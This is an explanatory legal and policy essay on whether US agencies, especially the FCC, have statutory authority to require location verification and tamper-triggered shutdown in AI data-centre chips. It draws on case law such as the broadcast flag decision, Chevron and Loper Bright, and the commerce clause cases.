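# Legal authority to mandate safety features in general-purpose computing hardware

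## Hardware mandates and where an agency gets the power to issue one

General-purpose hardware means chips and computers that can run any program, unlike devices built for one task, such as pacemakers. Regulators have dictated for decades what cars and medical devices must contain, but it is far less settled whether an agency can do the same for processors. In the United States, the answer depends mostly on statutes that Congress wrote before AI chips existed, and on how readily judges will interpret them as granting a new power.

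Such an order is a design mandate, a legal rule that a product must contain, or must lack, a particular feature when its maker builds or sells it. The features now under discussion are hardware-enabled mechanisms, functions in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) that report on, verify or limit how people use the chip. Similar functions are already in use. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of the iPhone, where on-chip mechanisms block unauthorised apps. Google uses others to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The new idea is that the state should require such mechanisms and rely on them against the chip's own owner.

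### Safety features proposed for AI chips

Location verification is the proposal closest to ordinary use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip holds, and the server times the round trip. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip at most 150*t* kilometres from the server. For example, a chip whose reply arrives after ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If several servers do this, the chip must be in the region where the circles drawn around them overlap.

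An owner who delays a chip's replies only makes the chip look farther away, which a regulator can treat as suspicious. Speeding up the replies is more useful to a smuggler. Internet traffic takes detours, so an operator who wants a tighter estimate than the speed-of-light limit has to assume typical delays. A private fibre line that avoids the detours will then make a chip look nearer than it is. Stealing the key is worse still, because the owner can load it onto a second chip in a permitted country and have that chip reply instead.

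*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. It rated timing checks done in software as near-term, with an estimated cost below $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. Later, in November 2026, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced that its Fleet Intelligence tool, which customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips, covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Nvidia will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, the companies that rent out such processors, to use the tool. The tool's records are for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.

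The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told lawmakers in March 2026 that mandatory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of a pending tracking bill, the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, but its later announcement makes Foster's account easier to believe, though a tool that customers choose to run is easier to build than one that must check unwilling customers. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that timed checks backed by physical inspections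 could work at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would generate leads for investigators. It also warned that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

Tamper detection is harder because, as O'Gara and colleagues note, the user may be the attacker and has the device in hand. Chip security has traditionally protected the user from outsiders. Engineers distinguish tamper-evident hardware, which keeps a lasting trace of an attack for an inspector to find, from tamper-proof hardware, which defeats the attack. CNAS proposed starting with tamper evidence, which may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. More ambitious designs put sensors in a sealed enclosure and blow microscopic fuses when they detect an intrusion, which permanently disables the chip. In January 2024 CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to secure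 chips adequately. More than two years later, Ansari still classed such off-switches as "requires R&D".

An operating licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computing. The chip counts the computing it does, and when the allowance runs out it slows down or stops until the owner obtains a new key from the manufacturer or a regulator. The issuer signs each key, and the chip checks the signature against a code in memory that nobody can rewrite. A device number in the key prevents its use on a second chip, and a serial number that only increases prevents its reuse on the same chip. Intel already sells a similar system, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for a fee.

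Ansari discusses a design by the researcher James Petrie that spreads about 10,000 licence-checking circuits across a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, so silicon area is not the obstacle. But the design has no working prototype, and Ansari cites an estimate that, after development, it would take another four years for enough chips in use to have such features.

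An operating licence depends on usage metering, which could also be used on its own to report how much computation a customer has done. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power. But its engineers built them for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

Chips are easier to control than the programs they run, because sellers can refuse to supply a physical object, while anyone can copy a program or a trained model and send it across the world in minutes. Large training runs also need buildings and electricity that are hard to hide, and the number of operations gives a rough measure of how capable the resulting model is. The supply chain is concentrated, with TSMC in Taiwan making most advanced chips and Nvidia designing most of them. O'Gara and colleagues cite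 a figure that high-end AI chips were less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule confined to them would leave nearly all other computing alone. These advantages may not last, because better algorithms get more from the same hardware, and methods for training a model across many small sites make a large run harder to spot.

### The sample rule

Legal powers are easier to compare when applied to the same requirement. The sample rule here is that every AI chip sold for data centres must verify its location and stop working if someone tampers with it.

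The rule has two versions. The domestic version covers every such chip sold in the United States, even if a company in Texas buys it from a company in California and never moves it again. The export version covers only chips that leave the country. The legal difference is large, because Congress has long let the executive branch decide what may cross the border, while the domestic version regulates ordinary sales between Americans. The engineering difference may be small, since a maker that sells one design everywhere may prefer to put the feature in every chip.

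The rule's two duties also differ in how soon makers could meet them. A maker could meet the location duty in 2026 with software, at least for cooperative customers, but it could not yet ship a chip that reliably shuts itself down when a skilled owner attacks it. An agency that issued the whole rule today would therefore have to allow years of lead time or accept tamper evidence instead.

### Four legal forms that look alike

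Newspapers often call any government pressure on chip design a "mandate". The word covers four different things, and an agency may have the power to do one of them but not the others.

A design mandate binds every maker in a class. If the domestic version of the sample rule were law, a company would break it by selling a data-centre chip without location verification to any buyer. A product ban takes a product off the market, commonly because of who made it or where it came from, and the maker may have no way to fix the problem. The two can overlap, since a ban on "all chips without location verification" is in effect a design mandate. A fair test for a design mandate is whether the maker can get back into the market by changing the design.

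A licence condition applies only to someone who needs the licence. CNAS, for example, suggested that the Commerce Department make export licences easier or harder to get depending on the chip's security features. Such a scheme would not bind a company that never exports. (An export licence is a government document, unlike the operating licence described above, which is a key that the chip reads.) A condition of government purchase has even less legal force, because the government is acting as a customer. It can refuse to buy chips that lack a feature, but the maker can sell to somebody else. In practice, the government is a large enough customer that its terms may still influence the whole market.

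Nvidia's demand that foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence is a term that a private company sets for its customers, so it is none of the four. It shows that the feature can work at some scale, but it doesn't help a court decide whether an agency could have ordered it.

### Delegated authority

The US Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress. An agency has only delegated authority, which means it can make rules only where a statute gives it that power. An agency usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule. A company that objects can then sue, and federal judges will set the rule aside if it goes further than the statute allows. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communication by wire and radio, lost such a case in 2005 over a rule requiring television receivers to obey an anti-copying signal.

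The comparison is awkward for general-purpose hardware because Congress tends to grant authority by activity or type of product, such as broadcasting, exporting, motor vehicles, or medical devices. A processor can be used in all of these but isn't specific to any of them. An agency that wants to issue the sample rule will therefore nearly always have to argue that a statute about something else also covers the chip.

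### How courts read an agency's statute

For forty years such an argument had a good chance in court. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) decision to treat a whole factory as a single "source" of air pollution, a word whose meaning Congress had left open. The Court also set out a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had directly settled the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even when the judge would have read the words differently. Federal courts cited the decision in more than 18,000 opinions, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the doctrine.

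In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers who monitor their catch, under a statute that did not plainly authorise the charge. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies work, requires judges to use independent judgment in deciding whether an agency has stayed within its powers. They may not defer to the agency merely because the statute is ambiguous.

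A court may still find an agency's view of a law persuasive, especially when the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and has held it consistently since. Congress can also expressly leave a matter to an agency's discretion, with words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency gave proper reasons for what it did within them. Neither point is much help to an agency that claims power over chips for the first time under a law it has administered for decades.

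Suppose a statute lets an agency set standards for "communications equipment", and the agency decides that the phrase includes AI chips because data centres exchange data over networks. Since *Loper Bright*, the agency has to persuade the judge that this is the best reading of the statute, whereas under *Chevron* it needed to show only that the reading was permissible.

An agency that mandates hardware features may also face the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court reviewed an Obama-era climate rule. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA had usually taken this to mean cleaner equipment or better operation at each plant, but the rule set limits that assumed a nationwide shift from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Court held that an agency claiming a power of vast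 economic and political significance needs "clear congressional authorization", not just a plausible reading of the text. The majority was suspicious because the power was new, the provision was old and seldom used, and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar programmes. Because of that last factor, the Chip Security Act could weaken the case of an agency claiming that it already holds the power the bill would confer, particularly if Congress votes the bill down.

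The status of the major questions doctrine is less certain than it was. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that an economic emergency statute that lets the president "regulate" imports does not authorize tariffs. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion that relied on the doctrine, so that part sets no precedent, as the law firm Dorsey & Whitney notes. The other three Justices in the majority reached the same result without it. The split does little to help an agency, since the president's claim of power failed under both approaches.

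No court has decided whether a mandate for AI chips would count as a major question. The agency could argue that the rule covers a tiny class of chips and that location checks cost little. A challenger would answer that the rule requires a shutdown function in every one of those chips, and that an industry in which a single data centre can cost billions of dollars depends on them. The challenger seems to have the stronger argument against the domestic version of the sample rule. A rule limited to location reports on exported chips would look much more like routine regulation.

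### Powers an agency might invoke

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, surveyed federal powers that might reach AI hardware or the models that run on it. Together with the statutes on communications and product safety, the candidates for the sample rule are these:

- the FCC's power over communication by wire and radio, including its ancillary jurisdiction, an implied power to make rules reasonably needed for duties that a statute expressly gives it;
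- the FCC's power over radio emissions, which it uses through equipment authorization, the approval that most devices emitting radio energy need before import or sale;
- powers to keep equipment off the market on national security grounds, held by the FCC and the Commerce Department;
- export controls, which BIS administers;
- emergency and defence powers, among them the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, section 606(c) of the Communications Act and the Defense Production Act;
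- product safety statutes for cars, medical devices, consumer goods and aircraft;
- the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive business practices;
- conditions on federal contracts and grants.

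## The broadcast flag case and the limits of power over transmissions

The FCC's broadcast flag rule, which the agency lost in court in 2005, resembles the sample rule even though it concerned television. It ordered the makers of televisions and some ordinary computers to build in a function that limited what owners could do with them, and to make that function hard to defeat. No statute mentioned such a function, so the FCC relied on its general power over communication. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules, held that this power was not enough. An agency that tried to regulate AI chips on the same basis would have to overcome the court's reasoning.

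### The flag and the 2003 order

In the early 2000s American television stations were switching from analogue to digital. Viewers can copy a digital programme repeatedly without losing quality, and studios and broadcasters feared that people would share copies online. They told the FCC that their most valuable programmes would move to pay television unless the agency protected free broadcasts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Protection of Digital Television* (2007), a group of media, electronics and computer companies settled on a mild form of protection because they thought stricter forms, such as encrypting broadcasts at the source, were too expensive or technically unworkable.

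Their compromise was the broadcast flag, a digital code that a station could choose to embed in its signal. Because the flag didn't scramble the signal, it worked only if the receiving device detected it and then blocked redistribution of the programme. In November 2003 the FCC therefore ordered that every device made on or after 1 July 2005 that could receive digital broadcasts must recognise the flag and comply with it. The order covered televisions, DVD players and digital video recorders, as well as computers that could receive television. Equipment made before the deadline was exempt.

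The order required makers to ensure that the protection was difficult to get round for "an ordinary user using generally available tools or equipment". A tamper-resistance duty on makers of AI chips would be of the same kind, although the owner of a smuggled rack of chips may be a far more capable attacker.

The FCC knew that its legal authority was uncertain. Supporters of the flag had pointed to a 1996 statute on licences for digital television, but the agency didn't invoke it, as Edwards (2005) recounts in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*. The agency relied on ancillary jurisdiction alone, and acknowledged that this might be the first time it had used that power over equipment makers this way. Commissioner Kathleen Abernathy voted for the order but said the agency should be "wary of adopting significant new regulations where Congress has not spoken".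 She hoped that a court would review the rules before they took effect.

The court struck down the rule eight weeks before it was due to take effect. The challengers, nine organisations representing libraries and consumers, first had to show that the rule would injure at least one of their members. They cited a librarian at North Carolina State University, whose library helped a Spanish teacher put short clips of a television show online for distance students. Devices that obeyed the flag would probably prevent this. The Motion Picture Association of America, which had joined the case on the FCC's side, replied that any harm would come from manufacturers, who might yet win approval for more permissive devices. Judge Edwards called this argument "specious". So a customer who would lose a lawful use of a machine can challenge a design mandate, even if every manufacturer is willing to comply.

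### An implied power with two conditions

Congress gave the FCC express power over particular industries in separate parts of the Communications Act of 1934. Title II covers common carriers, such as telephone companies, which must serve the public on reasonable terms. Title III covers radio, including broadcast television. Title VI, which Congress added in 1984, covers cable television. Title I is more general: it applies the Act to "all interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio" and lets the FCC make such rules "as may be necessary in the execution of its functions". Courts derived the FCC's ancillary jurisdiction from those two phrases.

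They did so in disputes over cable television, before Title VI existed. Early cable companies used antennas to pick up broadcasts from distant stations and sent them to subscribers by wire. The FCC limited the area in which one such company could operate, to protect the local stations it licensed, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in *United States v. Southwestern Cable* (1968). Cable systems clearly carried communication by wire, and the FCC had a duty under Title III to see that broadcasting reached communities across the country, an effort that unchecked cable companies might undermine. But the Court confined the new power to rules that were "reasonably ancillary" to the FCC's responsibilities for broadcasting, and declined to decide how else the agency might regulate cable.

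The FCC soon went further, requiring cable systems with 3,500 or more subscribers to offer programmes of their own alongside the broadcasts they carried. In *United States v. Midwest Video* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld the rule 5–4. Four justices thought it would serve the FCC's established aims for broadcasting by giving communities more outlets and viewers more choice. Chief Justice Warren Burger supplied the fifth vote, but warned that the agency's position "strains the outer limits" of its jurisdiction.

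In *FCC v. Midwest Video* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the FCC had exceeded its authority over cable. The agency had required cable systems to provide at least 20 channels, open some of them to outsiders and supply the equipment those outsiders needed. These rules treated cable companies like telephone companies, which have to carry whatever their customers send. The Communications Act forbids the FCC to treat broadcasters that way. The Court reasoned that because the FCC's power over cable derived from broadcasting law, it was subject to the limits in that law, and that without them it "would be unbounded".

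From these cases the D.C. Circuit drew a test with two parts, and the FCC accepted it:

- the subject condition: the thing regulated must be interstate or foreign communication by wire or radio;
- the duty condition: the rule must be reasonably ancillary to a responsibility that a statute gives the FCC.

The subject condition was easily met in the cable cases, because the cable companies' whole business was carrying signals. The justices disagreed about the duty condition. The flag case was decided on the subject condition, which courts had seldom had reason to examine.

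### Whether a receiver counts as communication

The FCC's best argument relied on the Act's definitions of wire and radio communication, which include the transmission of signals and also "all instrumentalities, facilities, apparatus, and services" that are "incidental to such transmission". A television receiver is apparatus, and broadcasting would be useless without it. The FCC concluded that its general power covers receivers at all times, including when they are copying a programme they have already received.

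The challengers' broad reply was that the Act covers receiving "services" but not receiving "apparatuses" unless Congress specifies otherwise. *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commissions*, a summary of their argument on the website of the digital-rights group EFF, includes this reply. Their narrow reply was that a station can transmit a programme and a set can receive it without the flag, and that the flag has no effect until the transmission is over.

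Edwards read the definition narrowly, as covering only apparatus "incidental to" transmission rather than every apparatus with some connection to broadcasting. He held that the FCC's general power covers, at most, receiving equipment while it is engaged in communication. The flag rules fell outside that power because they applied to "devices that receive communications after those communications have occurred". The opinion called the rules "ancillary to nothing", and the court didn't need to decide which of the FCC's duties they might serve.

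The words of the Act do not quite compel this result. "Incidental to such transmission" could describe a type of equipment instead of a moment in its use, just as a fire engine is still emergency equipment when it is parked. Edwards's argument about the consequences was stronger. On the FCC's reading, the agency could regulate everything done by any machine that ever received a signal, and the subject condition would exclude almost nothing. The electronics company Philips had made this point during the rulemaking, arguing that if the FCC were right, it would already have "plenary authority to regulate consumer electronics and computer devices", and Congress would have had no reason to pass several statutes on specific features of those devices.

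The agency's history also weakened its case. In more than 70 years it had never claimed such a power, and it had told Congress that it had none. Edwards quoted the Supreme Court's earlier statement that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes". A judge who reasoned this way today would probably also cite the major questions doctrine.

The flag stopped people from sending programmes over the internet, which is itself communication by wire. Edwards did not discuss that transmission, and treated the communication as finished once the television broadcast had arrived. The FCC had defended its order as a rule about broadcast receivers. An agency that instead defended a similar rule as a limit on what a device may transmit would have a somewhat better case on the subject condition.

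### The Sears Tower and the television tuner

Edwards found support in a 1972 dispute about a skyscraper. A group of Chicago viewers complained that the planned Sears Tower would throw "multiple ghost images" onto television screens across the area, and asked the FCC to stop construction until Sears had protected their reception. The FCC answered that it had no power over buildings, and the viewers went to court. They argued that the FCC could regulate any activity that "substantially affects" communications, as Swygert (1972) describes in *Illinois Citizens Committee for Broadcasting v. Federal Communications Commission*. The history of cable gave them some encouragement, because the FCC had at first denied having jurisdiction over cable, then changed its mind and won in the Supreme Court.

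The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, rejected the theory that the FCC's general power extends to everything that affects communication. The theory would have brought a wide range of activities under the agency, many of them not even remotely electronic. Judge Swygert noted that even for aircraft safety, Congress had needed a statute to involve a federal agency in the height of buildings, and that agency could only give an advisory opinion that a tower was a hazard. The ruling closes off one argument for FCC power over AI chips. People may use the chips to run systems that flood networks with traffic or help attackers break into them, but that effect on communication does not by itself bring the chips under the FCC's general power.

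The All Channel Receiver Act of 1962 is further evidence that the FCC had no general power over receivers. In the 1950s most American television sets could receive only the VHF band, so stations on the newer UHF band had few viewers and the band stayed largely empty. The act let the FCC require that sets be "capable of adequately receiving" every channel. Congress would have had little reason to pass it if the agency already had that power.

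*Electronic Industries Association Consumer Electronics Group v. Federal Communications Commission* (Tamm, 1980) describes how Congress limited the FCC's authority over television design. The original bill would have allowed the FCC to set "minimum performance standards" for all televisions. Manufacturers objected that this would open the door to regulation of the whole design, and a congressman wanted to prevent the agency from requiring colour sets or a certain size of screen or speaker. The House removed the phrase and let the FCC require only that sets be capable of receiving all channels. Newton Minow, the FCC's chairman, then worried that manufacturers would comply with tuners that barely worked. The Senate added "adequately" after he promised that the agency wanted "only the most limited authority" and would not demand the best possible reception.

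The 1980 case tested that promise. Tuner circuits add interference to the picture, which viewers see as "snow" and engineers measure in decibels. Typical UHF tuners measured 14 to 18 decibels, compared with 6 to 8 for VHF tuners. The FCC lowered its UHF limit from 18 decibels to 14, then ordered a further cut to 12, effective in October 1982 for new models and two years later for all sets. It admitted that no manufacturer could yet mass-produce sets that met the 12-decibel limit at reasonable cost without making them worse at rejecting other stations, but it was counting on the deadline to stimulate the research. One commissioner dissented, calling this "wishful thinking".

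In *Electronic Industries Ass'n Consumer Electronics Group v. Federal Communications Commission*, the D.C. Circuit struck down the 12-decibel limit. Judge Tamm held that the FCC could tighten its standards as the technology improved, but could not require a level of performance that existing technology could not deliver. Judge Wald dissented. She thought the Act was broad enough to allow the limit and that the agency had used it reasonably.

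The decision depends on the wording and history of one statute, so it does not prevent Congress from letting another agency require technology that does not yet exist. It would still be a problem for the sample rule, because no maker can yet meet the shutdown duty. An agency that imposed that duty under a statute with similarly modest wording would repeat the FCC's 1978 mistake.

Edwards reasoned that if the FCC had no implied power to improve reception, it could not have an implied power over what a set does after reception ends. He drew the same conclusion from a 1982 amendment that let the agency require home electronics to withstand radio interference. Arguments of this type are weaker than arguments from the text, because Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists. Edwards used them only to confirm a view he had already reached on other grounds.

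### A tuner mandate that survived

The same court had upheld an FCC hardware mandate 18 months earlier. In August 2002 the FCC ordered that televisions with screens of 13 inches or more, along with video recorders and DVD players that receive broadcasts, must contain a digital tuner. It phased the rule in between July 2004 and July 2007, starting with the largest sets. The FCC wanted to break a market deadlock in which few people bought digital sets because there was little to watch on them, and broadcasters made few digital programmes because hardly anyone could watch. In 2001 only 0.2 per cent of households with televisions had the equipment to receive digital broadcasts over the air.

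The Consumer Electronics Association, which represents manufacturers, objected that Congress was thinking only of UHF in 1962. It lost, in an opinion by John Roberts, now the Chief Justice. The 1962 Act refers to "all frequencies allocated by the Commission to television broadcasting", and the FCC had allocated frequencies to digital television, so the text covered them. The association conceded this but complained that the agency was relying on a literal reading. Roberts (2003) wrote in *Consumer Electronics Association v. Federal Communications Commission* that this was "not the most damning criticism when it comes to statutory interpretation". The 1980 decision did not help the association either, because it concerned how good reception had to be, not which signals a set had to receive.

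The manufacturers' argument about cost also failed. About 85 per cent of households got their television by cable or satellite, and many of them would pay for a tuner they never used. Roberts answered that Congress had accepted this when it gave the FCC the power to require features. The association put the extra cost at $200 a set. The agency expected it to fall to between $50 and $75 by 2007, and the court found the agency's reasoning thin but sufficient.

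The D.C. Circuit did not object to hardware mandates as such. It let the FCC add perhaps $75 to the price of a television because Congress had granted the power, and it struck down the flag without considering what the flag would cost. Even an express power has limits, and Roberts noted that the 1962 Act does not cover a display screen that cannot receive broadcasts. The Act does not cover a data-centre chip either. To require a feature in one, the FCC would need another statute that orders it, and Congress has passed several statutes of that kind.

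### The attempt to supply the missing power

After the 2005 decision, supporters of the flag asked Congress to give the FCC the authority the court had said it lacked. In 2006 Senator Ted Stevens introduced the Digital Content Protection Act, which became part of two larger bills, S. 2686 and the Senate version of H.R. 5252. Either bill would have expressly authorized the FCC to put its flag order into effect, but Congress enacted neither.

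Both bills added exceptions to the FCC's rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency had refused to keep broadcasters from flagging news programmes because it was difficult to decide which content deserved protection. Both bills exempted news whose commercial value depends on timeliness, though they let broadcasters judge which programmes qualified. Both also made allowances for distance teaching, the subject of the librarians' complaint. S. 2686 would also have allowed people to send short excerpts over the internet and share programmes across a home network. Opponents of a mandate can bargain for such exceptions in Congress, and AI companies and their customers would presumably do the same with a bill on chips.

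The failure of the bills is weak evidence of what the 1934 Act means. Congress lets bills die for many reasons, and in the tuner case Roberts gave no weight to Congress's two failures to act on digital tuners. Repeated refusals by Congress carry more weight only where the major questions doctrine applies.

### What *Comcast* did to the duty condition

The court left the duty condition largely unexamined in the flag case but took it up five years later in a dispute over internet service. In 2007 subscribers found that Comcast, a cable company, was interfering with peer-to-peer programs, which let people exchange large files directly. The FCC ruled in 2008 that this contravened federal policy. Comcast conceded that its internet service was communication by wire, which satisfied the subject condition, but the agency lost on the duty condition.

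The FCC had relied mainly on statements of policy, including the opening section of the Communications Act, which calls for a "rapid, efficient" communication service at reasonable charges, and a 1996 declaration that it is US policy to promote the development of the internet. *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (Tatel, 2010) held that such statements give an agency no duties. They can help a court interpret a power, but the power must come from Title II, III or VI of the Act. Otherwise the FCC could impose on internet companies nearly any rule that applies to telephone, broadcast or cable companies. The agency's lawyer had admitted at the hearing that its theory might one day support full regulation of internet prices.

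Tatel reached this result by rereading the older cases that the FCC had won and finding a specific power behind each one. In a 1982 case, the FCC had required telephone companies to charge separately for equipment such as telephones and computer terminals, instead of including the cost in the price of service. The rule did not regulate the design of the equipment. The court upheld it because Title II makes the FCC responsible for reasonable telephone rates, and how companies charged for equipment affected those rates.

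*Comcast* therefore made the duty condition harder to satisfy, because the FCC must name a particular power and show that the new rule helps it exercise that power. Tatel suggested that where Congress has told the FCC to write a report, the agency might require companies it regulates to disclose the data needed for that report. But a duty to report could not justify rules on how an otherwise unregulated service operates.

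### The sample rule in two pieces

A chip computes, and it also sends and receives messages. The sample rule regulates both functions, and the FCC's chances of showing that it has legal authority differ between them.

An AI chip transmits nothing when it multiplies numbers held in its own memory. The duty to stop working after tampering is meant to prevent such calculations, so under the flag ruling the FCC has no ancillary power to impose it. The case against the FCC is even clearer than it was in 2005, because the flag at least governed material that had arrived by broadcast.

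For the location check, by contrast, the FCC would probably satisfy the subject condition. The server's challenge and the chip's reply are both communication by wire, and the chip is engaged in that communication when the rule applies to it. If the server is in another state or country, the communication is also interstate or foreign.

Even there, the FCC's authority is open to doubt, because it would be forcing a machine to send a message that its owner may not want to send. The nearest precedent is a rule that made cable companies offer their own programmes, which the Supreme Court upheld by one vote in 1972. Those companies already sent signals to the public, so they were much closer than processor makers to the businesses the FCC usually regulates.

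The location check fails the duty condition. Telephone rates, radio licences and cable service have nothing to do with where a processor is located. The FCC's most natural source for a relevant duty would be the opening section of the Communications Act, which mentions "the national defense" among the purposes for creating the agency. But the FCC relied on the same section in *Comcast*, and the court classed it as policy. The agency could try to link the check to its duties, for instance by arguing that people might use smuggled chips to attack telephone networks. But in a 1976 decision that Tatel followed, the D.C. Circuit looked for a rule whose "primary impact" would further one of the FCC's express purposes, and the primary impact of a location check is on who gets to use AI chips.

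Even if a court allowed the FCC to require the reply, the rule would be weak, because an owner could block the messages and keep computing. To make the check effective, the FCC would have to require the chip to slow down or stop when it failed to reply, which would again be a rule about computing. Limiting the rule to exported chips would not help, because the ancillary jurisdiction cases give the FCC no additional power over devices leaving the country.

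### Chips that are always on a network

An advocate of FCC power could object that the division between computing and communicating is artificial in a modern data centre. Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips exchange partial results throughout the run. The flag decision allows the FCC to regulate equipment while it is engaged in communication, so the advocate could argue that the FCC may regulate a chip at any time if the chip is always communicating.

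The FCC would struggle to claim authority over hardware just because it is connected to a network, although the wording of the 2005 opinion does invite that argument. Title I covers only interstate and foreign communication, and most of the traffic in question passes between machines in the same building. The devices in the flag case also included computers, and the flag was needed because their owners could connect them to the internet. Judge Edwards looked at what the rule controlled at the moment it took effect, not at whether the device had a connection. If a connection were enough, the FCC could regulate every function of every phone and laptop, which is the unlimited power that he refused to recognise.

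The objection also addresses only the subject condition. *Comcast* involved a service that consists only of communication, and the FCC lost because it could not tie its order to a statutory duty. The 1976 decision is even more relevant because it concerned two-way services over cable, some of which, in the court's words, involved "one computer talking to another". The court threw out the FCC's orders because they did nothing for broadcasting.

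The objection is stronger for hardware built to move data, such as the switches and network adapters that link processors. A rule on how those parts handle traffic between states would regulate transmission. As manufacturers combine networking and processing in a single package, judges will find it harder to separate the two, and the FCC could use that difficulty to claim authority if it ever had a statutory duty that the rule would serve.

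### The holding after *Chevron*

When the D.C. Circuit decided the flag case, judges still had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The FCC asked for that deference, but the court refused. Edwards reasoned that courts owe deference only where Congress has delegated power over the area in question, and added that the agency would lose at either step of the *Chevron* test. Because the holding did not depend on *Chevron* deference, it still stood after *Loper Bright* ended that deference. It is now stronger, because an agency can no longer seek deference by arguing that "apparatus" is ambiguous and that its own reading is permissible.

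The end of *Chevron* also removes a weakness in Edwards's reasoning. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Supreme Court held that judges owed the same deference to an agency's view of its own jurisdiction as to its other readings of a statute. This cast doubt on the threshold step in his reasoning, though not on his conclusion that the FCC's reading was implausible. That doubt no longer matters because judges no longer owe agencies such deference on either kind of question.

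The tuner decision is secure for a similar reason. Roberts applied both steps of *Chevron*, but he found that the plain text of the 1962 Act supported the FCC, and a court exercising independent judgment would very likely agree.

The broadcast flag ruling binds only the D.C. Circuit. A company or a customer can often challenge an FCC order in a different appeals court, which would interpret the 1934 Act independently and might decide that a receiver is "incidental" to transmission even when it is idle. The FCC would then have met the subject condition for a television, and perhaps for a networked chip. It would still have to find a duty in Title II, III or VI that a rule about AI chips could serve.

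## Regulating the maker of a device instead of its user

The FCC lost the flag case because no statute authorized its rule, but the Communications Act gives the agency one express power over how companies build hardware. Section 302a lets it regulate devices whose stray radio energy could interfere with radio communication, and the FCC has applied its rules on stray emissions to computers since 1979. Before Congress passed the section in 1968, the agency could act against a person who used an interfering machine but not against the company that made it.

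A handful of companies design AI chips, and thousands of customers run them. A rule on manufacture puts the safety feature into every chip before it is first used, so inspectors don't have to catch customers breaking the rule, as they would with a rule on use. Until 1941, judges read the Constitution as restricting federal regulation of manufacturing.

### When manufacture was outside the commerce power

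Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists. Most federal regulation of business depends on the commerce clause, which lets Congress regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. Judges once held that making a product was not commerce, and under that view Congress could not have imposed the domestic version of the sample rule even by statute.

The leading case, *United States v. E. C. Knight Company* (1895), arose after the American Sugar Refining Company bought four Philadelphia refineries in 1892. The refineries produced about a third of the country's refined sugar, and buying them gave the company nearly complete control of the business. The government sued under the Sherman Act, the antitrust statute of 1890. Chief Justice Fuller held for the Supreme Court that the Act did not reach a monopoly in manufacturing, because "Commerce succeeds to manufacture, and is not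 a part of it." He feared that if Congress could regulate every industry whose output might eventually cross a state line, the states would have little business left to control. Justice Harlan, dissenting, thought it would be regrettable if the national government could do nothing about a combination that controlled the trade in a food every household needed.

Congress then tried a less direct method. A 1916 statute barred goods from interstate shipment if, in the previous 30 days, the factory had employed children under 14 or had made those aged 14 to 16 work more than eight hours a day. A father whose two sons worked in a cotton mill in Charlotte, North Carolina, challenged the statute and won in the Supreme Court in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918). Justice Day accepted that Congress could keep lottery tickets and impure food out of interstate trade, because shipping them helped to cause the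 harm. But he reasoned that cloth was harmless whoever had woven it, and that its production was "a matter of local regulation". Under this reasoning, Congress might have barred a dangerous chip from crossing state lines, but it could not have regulated a chip built and sold within California.

The Court abandoned this position in *U.S. v. Darby* (1941). The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour, and required extra pay after 44 hours a week, for workers who produced goods for interstate commerce. Prosecutors charged Fred Darby, a lumber manufacturer in Georgia, with paying less than the Act required and shipping the lumber to other states. The justices unanimously upheld the Act and expressly overruled *Hammer*. They held that Congress could exclude from interstate trade any goods that it considered harmful to public health, morals or welfare, and that its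 motive was not the courts' concern. Congress could also regulate production directly, if that was a reasonable way to make the exclusion work.

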